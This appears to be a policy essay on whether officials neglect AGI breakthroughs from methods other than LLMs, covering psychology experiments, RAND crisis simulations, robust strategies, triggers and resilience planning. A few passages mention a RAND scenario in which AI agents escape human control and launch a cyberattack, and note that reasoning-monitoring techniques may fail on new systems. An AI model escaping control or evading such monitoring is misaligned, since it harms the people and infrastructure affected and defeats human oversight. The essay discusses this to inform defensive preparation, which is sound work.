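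The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to this combination in 2024. InformationWeek's *The New Cold War* reports that it called for a "Manhattan Project" to develop AGI before China could. The commission wanted the government to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which makes sense if AGI mainly requires more of what they already do. The original Manhattan Project was more cautious. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so the government paid for several ways of enriching uranium and for plutonium production.

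## Do decision makers neglect breakthroughs they cannot foresee?

Psychologists and political scientists have found several habits that could lead officials to give too little weight to breakthroughs they cannot foresee. They found these habits among students, car mechanics and voters, so the evidence about people who make AI policy is only indirect. Other experiments show people giving too much weight to dangers they can easily picture. If officials do neglect unforeseen breakthroughs, they may be right to, since it is hard to prepare for something nobody can describe.

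### Causes missing from a list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged on each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8 of the 100 under "all other problems".

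A second group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. The first group had put 39 cars on those three branches, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics did better, but still raised the number only about half as much as they should have.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found the same kind of underestimate and tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that aren't in front of them. They may count a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as a broken starter under "battery". Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, which isn't irrational. An official who reads a report by well-known experts with four scenarios for AGI could easily make the same assumption.

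The experiment probably applies fairly well to officials who plan from a list of scenarios. It applies less well to discoveries that nobody has made, such as a new training method, because Fischhoff and colleagues left out causes that their participants already knew about and could have remembered, such as the ignition. But AI has surprised people so often that officials may be less inclined to think any list is complete.

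The experiment also differs from AGI forecasting in that everyone knew the car hadn't started and only had to divide 100 cases among the possible causes. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive by a given date, so a long list of possible paradigm shifts may keep people from neglecting some routes to it but lead them to overestimate the total probability. Psychologists have found that people who judge the parts of a category separately often arrive at a higher total than people who judge the whole.

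### Rare events and experience

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people treat a rare event differently depending on how they learn about it. Half of their 100 students read the odds. The other half learned them by clicking buttons that produced sample outcomes, and could sample as often as they liked before choosing.

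In one choice, students could take a certain loss of 3 units or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. The students who clicked also gave less weight to a rare gain. Only 20% of them chose a 10% chance of winning 32 over a certain 3, compared with 48% of those who read the odds.

Much of this comes from small samples. The typical student clicked about 15 times in all, or seven or eight per button, and the chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9^7 = 48%. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the students made fairly sensible choices given what they had seen. If so, a longer record would have helped them more than better judgment.

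Officials also have only a short time in office to learn from. If advances as big as the transformer come once every 16 years on average, someone who serves four years has a 78% chance of seeing none, but will see existing models improve every few months. However, officials also read history, forecasts and briefings, and people who are given explicit odds generally give rare events as much weight as they deserve, or more. A briefing that states the probability of a breakthrough might therefore remove much of this bias.

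How the briefing expresses the number also matters. In a 1978 paper on seat belts, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out that a driver's chance of dying on any one trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which hardly seems enough to justify buckling up. Over a lifetime of driving, the chance was about 1 in 100, and people who considered the lifetime risk were more favorable to seat belts. Similarly, a 5% chance of a paradigm shift each year is easy to ignore, but it adds up to about 40% over ten years.

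### What voters reward

Elected officials may have little reason to prepare for a risk even when they understand it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

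The finding concerns floods and hurricanes, which are familiar disasters. It suggests that governments prepare too little for disasters in general, but it doesn't show whether they prepare even less for unforeseen ones. It also applies less to civil servants and company executives, who don't face voters, and to AGI preparations with benefits that people can see now, such as better protection against hackers. It applies best to measures that cost money, produce nothing visible, and help only in a crisis that may come under another president.

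RAND researchers expect something similar to happen with AGI, for a different reason. In *Infinite Potential*, one of a series of reports on simulated AI crises, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the American government to deal with mainly in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and particular incidents.

### Dangers that are easy to picture

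People overestimate some rare dangers. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Participants greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism and underestimated deaths from diabetes and stomach cancer. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed around 15 times as many.

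Lichtenstein and colleagues traced these errors partly to how often people hear about a cause of death and how easy it is to remember or imagine. Telling participants to avoid the bias did not help. People can also hear about a danger often and imagine it easily before it has hurt anyone. During the debate over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when biologists were learning to move genes between organisms, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that they were hypothetical.

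Vivid scenarios about AI are common. In the RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) observes that much strategic thinking about AI has focused on extremes such as human extinction and radical abundance, and argues for more attention to the many futures in between. Policymakers also use fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do. In *The rise of the futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) call this practice "futurethink" and consider it dangerous.

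When people imagine AGI, they usually picture a machine taking over or a rival country developing it first. Hardly anyone pictures a new training algorithm, which could help explain how officials might overestimate AGI and still overlook unfamiliar methods.

### RAND's simulated crises

RAND has come closest to watching policymakers deal with AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, October 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the president in two rounds. In the first, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

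Rich Girven of RAND writes that the whole series had covered nine scenarios in 52 two-hour runs, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part. The total of more than 1,400 player hours works out at about 13 people per run. At that average, the six runs of Two Moonshots would have had roughly 80 places. The mix of participants varied. In four runs of a different scenario, in which AI agents escape human control, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

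In Two Moonshots, participants often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Beyond that, they disagreed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures.

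These choices suggest that participants assumed AGI would come from scaling up today's methods, which takes money, electricity and data. But the scenario encouraged that assumption by beginning with a $200 billion program and continuing with a leading AI company. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI quickly, which would be useful whatever method a developer used.

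The exercises can't show whether officials neglect unforeseen breakthroughs, because RAND told participants what had happened. Smith and colleagues write that the scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future and that participants assume technology has not changed much, except as described in the scenario. This keeps a two-hour discussion manageable but rules out unforeseen breakthroughs. RAND could test for neglect by telling some groups that the AGI came from an LLM and others that it came from a small company using an unknown method, then comparing their recommendations.

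### If progress stalls

Neglect could get worse if AI stopped improving for a while. Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that politicians would relax during a plateau and that companies would press them to remove safety rules to revive growth. People who had warned of fast-growing dangers would seem to have raised a false alarm, so officials would trust them less the next time.

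Meanwhile, Leicht expects the conditions for a sudden advance to improve. Chips would keep getting cheaper, and the supply of energy and trained people would keep growing, since other industries need them too. A new method could then use all of this at once. Leicht imagines LLMs arriving when computing was 100 times as cost-efficient. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown fourfold a year, so that would be like more than three years of scaling in a single step. Businesses and the public would also be used to AI by then, so they would adopt the new version faster than they adopted ChatGPT, leaving less time to find its faults.

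A new method might also have different faults. Leicht points out that safety techniques often suit a particular kind of system. For example, techniques for reading an LLM's written reasoning may not work on the next system if it doesn't write its reasoning down.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it on LLMs, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model a month after Leicht published it in August 2024. A plateau might also shrink the reserves Leicht describes if investors stopped paying for data centers. Under Gott's formula, the chance of another transformer-sized advance in the next five years is 36% after nine years without one and 25% after 15, so a six-year plateau should make officials somewhat less worried about a sudden advance. The complacency Leicht describes would be a mistake only if they relaxed much more than that.

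### Whether neglect is a mistake

The best defense of officials who ignore unforeseen breakthroughs is that they can't prepare for an event without knowing what it will be or when it will happen. They can't write safety rules for an unknown design or train inspectors to examine it. If they spent money on guesses, most of it would go to wrong ones, leaving less for known problems.

This is a good argument against preparing for particular breakthroughs, but a weaker one against preparing for breakthroughs in general. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unforeseen method leads to AGI, spread evenly over ten possible routes, and that being unprepared would cause the same loss on any of them. Each route has a 2% chance. A measure that halves the harm on one route saves

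2% × 1/2 = 1% of the possible loss.

A measure that cuts the harm by only a tenth, but does so on every route, saves

20% × 1/10 = 2% of the possible loss.

The general measure is only a fifth as effective on any single route, but it works on all ten, so on average it saves twice as much. Officials don't need to know what the ten routes are. If one route held more than a fifth of the probability, the measure aimed at that route would be better, so the result depends on officials having little idea which route is most likely.

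Officials also have to consider today's methods. Suppose there is a separate 30% chance that these lead to AGI, with the same possible loss.

| Measure | Saved on today's methods | Saved on unforeseen routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the harm on one unforeseen route | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Cuts the harm by a tenth on every route | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Halves the harm from today's methods | 15% | 0% | 15% |

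If all three measures cost the same, an official who can afford only one should choose the last and leave the unforeseen routes alone. Most of the general measure's benefit also comes from reducing harm from today's methods, so officials might adopt it without considering unforeseen breakthroughs at all. But once the harm from today's methods has been halved three times, halving it again would save 1.9%, whereas the general measure would save 2.4%. On these numbers, a government can reasonably concentrate on LLMs when it begins to prepare, but it would be a mistake to keep doing only that.

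The calculation depends most on the assumption that some measures work on every route. RAND's scenario about escaped AI agents offers some reasonable candidates. Participants first had to respond to a huge cyberattack without knowing who was behind it. They looked for steps that would help whether the culprit was China, terrorists or an AI. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised. Such steps should also help against an AI built in an unfamiliar way, but nobody can check that they would reduce the harm by a tenth, and a very capable AI might get around all of them.

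Decision makers can also foresee an event without knowing when it will happen. In *Driving in the Dark*, a paper on American defense planning, Danzig (2011) argues that it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. He cites the historian Niall Ferguson's finding that bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Investors had money at stake and had known for decades that a great European war was possible, but they couldn't tell when it would come.

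Officials can find reasons to wait even when they know what a danger is and when it would arrive. In 2024, NASA and other agencies rehearsed their response to an imaginary asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth on a known date about 14 years away. NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024) lists the long timeline, combined with large uncertainties about the asteroid, as something that complicated decisions. It also lists limited readiness to launch the necessary space missions quickly. Not knowing what AI breakthroughs will be or when they will come is therefore probably not the only reason that governments do little about them.

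### Robust strategies

A robust strategy does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Suppose plan A scores 10 if AGI comes from LLMs and 1 if it comes from something else, while plan B scores 7 and 6. If the chance of something else is *p*, plan A's expected score is 10 − 9*p* and plan B's is 7 − *p*, so plan B is better on average only if *p* is above 37.5%. A planner who thinks *p* is 20% but has little confidence in that figure might still choose B, because its worst result is 6 and A's is 1.

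Plan B scores three points lower in the future that the planner thinks most likely, so robustness is a kind of insurance, and a planner can give up too much for it. Robustness also depends on which futures the planner considers. RAND analysts have tried to avoid relying on a handful of scenarios by using software to generate thousands or even millions, including some that seem implausible, and testing plans against them all. Danzig approves of this but warns that it doesn't remove the need to prepare for failure. Software can only vary the factors that somebody thought to include, so it has the same problem as the car diagram on a larger scale.

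Sarma and colleagues similarly think American planners should prepare for AGI as they do for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also give a reason, besides psychology, why decision makers make little use of forecasts. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that. A forecast of the danger with and without the policy would be more useful, but it is very hard to make for a method nobody has foreseen.

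### Triggers

If officials agree in advance on which events will trigger a change of policy, they can postpone expensive measures without arguing later about whether the situation is serious enough. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or largely automates more than half of AI research.

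The software trigger could be met soon. Two working weeks is about 80 hours, or 1.6 doublings from METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours. At the recent pace, AI will reach 80 hours around May 2027. But METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and Sarma and colleagues don't say how reliable the AI has to be. Requiring a higher success rate would make the date later, so officials would need to settle on a rate beforehand.

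Both triggers test ability, so they could in principle detect progress by any method, but in practice they fit LLMs' progress from short programming tasks to longer ones. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would do worse than LLMs at most paid work until shortly before it overtook everyone, neither trigger would reveal it in time. LLMs might also set off both triggers first, and officials might then spend everything on LLMs because they already knew about them.

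Danzig describes the same problem in biological defense. Air monitors for biological attacks test for a short list of known germs, but an attacker can modify a germ or make a new one. The equivalent for AI is a list of benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues partly address this by calling for monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in a trend, and for several imperfect indicators instead of one. A government could, for example, agree to investigate any system that matched the leading models on a secret test with a hundredth of their compute. It could then respond to a breakthrough without having predicted it, but only if someone submitted the system for testing.

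More sensitive triggers will also produce more false alarms. Developers sometimes get remarkable results on one test that mean little elsewhere, and officials who respond to several of these may stop paying attention. It makes sense to begin with a response that takes few resources, such as sending experts to look, and to require stronger evidence for larger ones. An alarm is also of little use unless officials know what they will do next. In the scenario about escaped agents, participants said the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce a response plan.

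### Planning to be wrong

Danzig recommends assuming that long-range predictions will fail and getting better at coping when they do. In the 1960s, the Pentagon began to measure most of its investments against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Planners thought that forces ready for such a war could easily deal with anything smaller. Decades later in Iraq, American tanks used too much fuel for the roads and supply lines available, and bombs hidden in the road destroyed other armored vehicles. Danzig wrote about tanks and vaccines, but much of what he describes applies to AI. A government that had prepared thoroughly for AGI from a few large LLM companies might similarly assume it was ready for AGI from anyone else.

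He proposes five changes:

- Make decisions faster, but postpone those that can wait until more is known.
- Build factories that can switch quickly to different products.
- Choose equipment that people can adapt to new uses.
- Buy more equipment for short-term use.
- Support several competing approaches, even if this looks wasteful.

Danzig gives the example of a vaccine program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that prepared for a disease without knowing which one. The program invested in a production system that could make many different proteins, and showed that it could produce a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. For AI, the equivalent might be a permanent team of experts who can examine an unfamiliar system within days. Leicht also thinks governments should invest in expertise, tools and access, because these depend less on one view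 of the future than fixed rules do.

Being able to act quickly doesn't help if decision makers disagree about what they are seeing. Between 2005 and 2008, roadside bombs caused 50–80% of American deaths in Iraq. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them. According to a study Danzig cites, the delay was mostly due to resistance from military leaders, who thought the vehicles were useful only for a kind of war they hoped would soon be over. If another method overtook LLMs, officials who had built a strategy around LLMs might be just as slow to accept it.

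Some of the advice is also easier to follow with equipment than with AI. A military can buy two kinds of truck and see which works better. But a government that funds ten unusual approaches to AI may pay for nine failures, and if the tenth succeeds, a dangerous technology could arrive sooner. Funding several ways of defending against AI avoids that risk.

### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea of resilience to competition between countries. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their model is the Cold War, when the nuclear powers made a surprise attack less attractive by ensuring that enough of their own weapons would survive it. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its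 AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-improving AI weapons. They don't propose to win the race or slow it down, and they intend the strategy to work whatever course AGI takes.

Protecting power grids and communications doesn't require knowing how a rival's AI works, so this approach is well suited to an unforeseen breakthrough. Jackson adds an economic argument. Suppose one country starts gaining 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 of them to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later with the same yearly gain but loses only 10. Its net gain is 90 units a year, compared with the first country's 60, so it catches up six years after the first country started. On this view, being better prepared can make up for missing a breakthrough, provided the first country hasn't used its two-year lead to gain a permanent advantage.

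That condition is also the strategy's weak point. Nuclear planners knew what a missile could do and could calculate how many submarines would survive an attack, but nobody can make a similar calculation for AGI built by an unknown method. If the first country to get AGI could disable everyone else's defenses, riding it out would fail, and the participants in Two Moonshots who wanted more aggressive action would have a stronger case. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is most useful if the first country's advantage is large but temporary, or if both sides are unsure how large it is.

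### The cost of preparing too early

Preparations cost money every year until the breakthrough comes, and it may never come. A 20% chance of a breakthrough, spread evenly over ten years, is about 2% a year. At those odds, a measure that would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss is worth about $2 billion a year. It is worth funding at $500 million a year but not at $5 billion, unless it also protects against something else.

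Early measures can also go out of date. A law about how developers should train and test LLMs may not cover the next kind of system, and may discourage research that would have made that system safer. If officials justify a measure by saying that danger is close and nothing happens, they lose some of the public's trust. Leicht advises people who warn about AI to mention the possibility of a plateau from the start, so that a few quiet years won't discredit them.

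These costs are a reason to start some preparations before others. Slow ones, such as training specialists and replacing vulnerable infrastructure, can't wait for a trigger. Officials can draft emergency powers and detailed technical rules much faster, and will write better ones when they know what kind of system they are dealing with. They can leave this drafting until a trigger occurs, as long as they have already decided who will do it.
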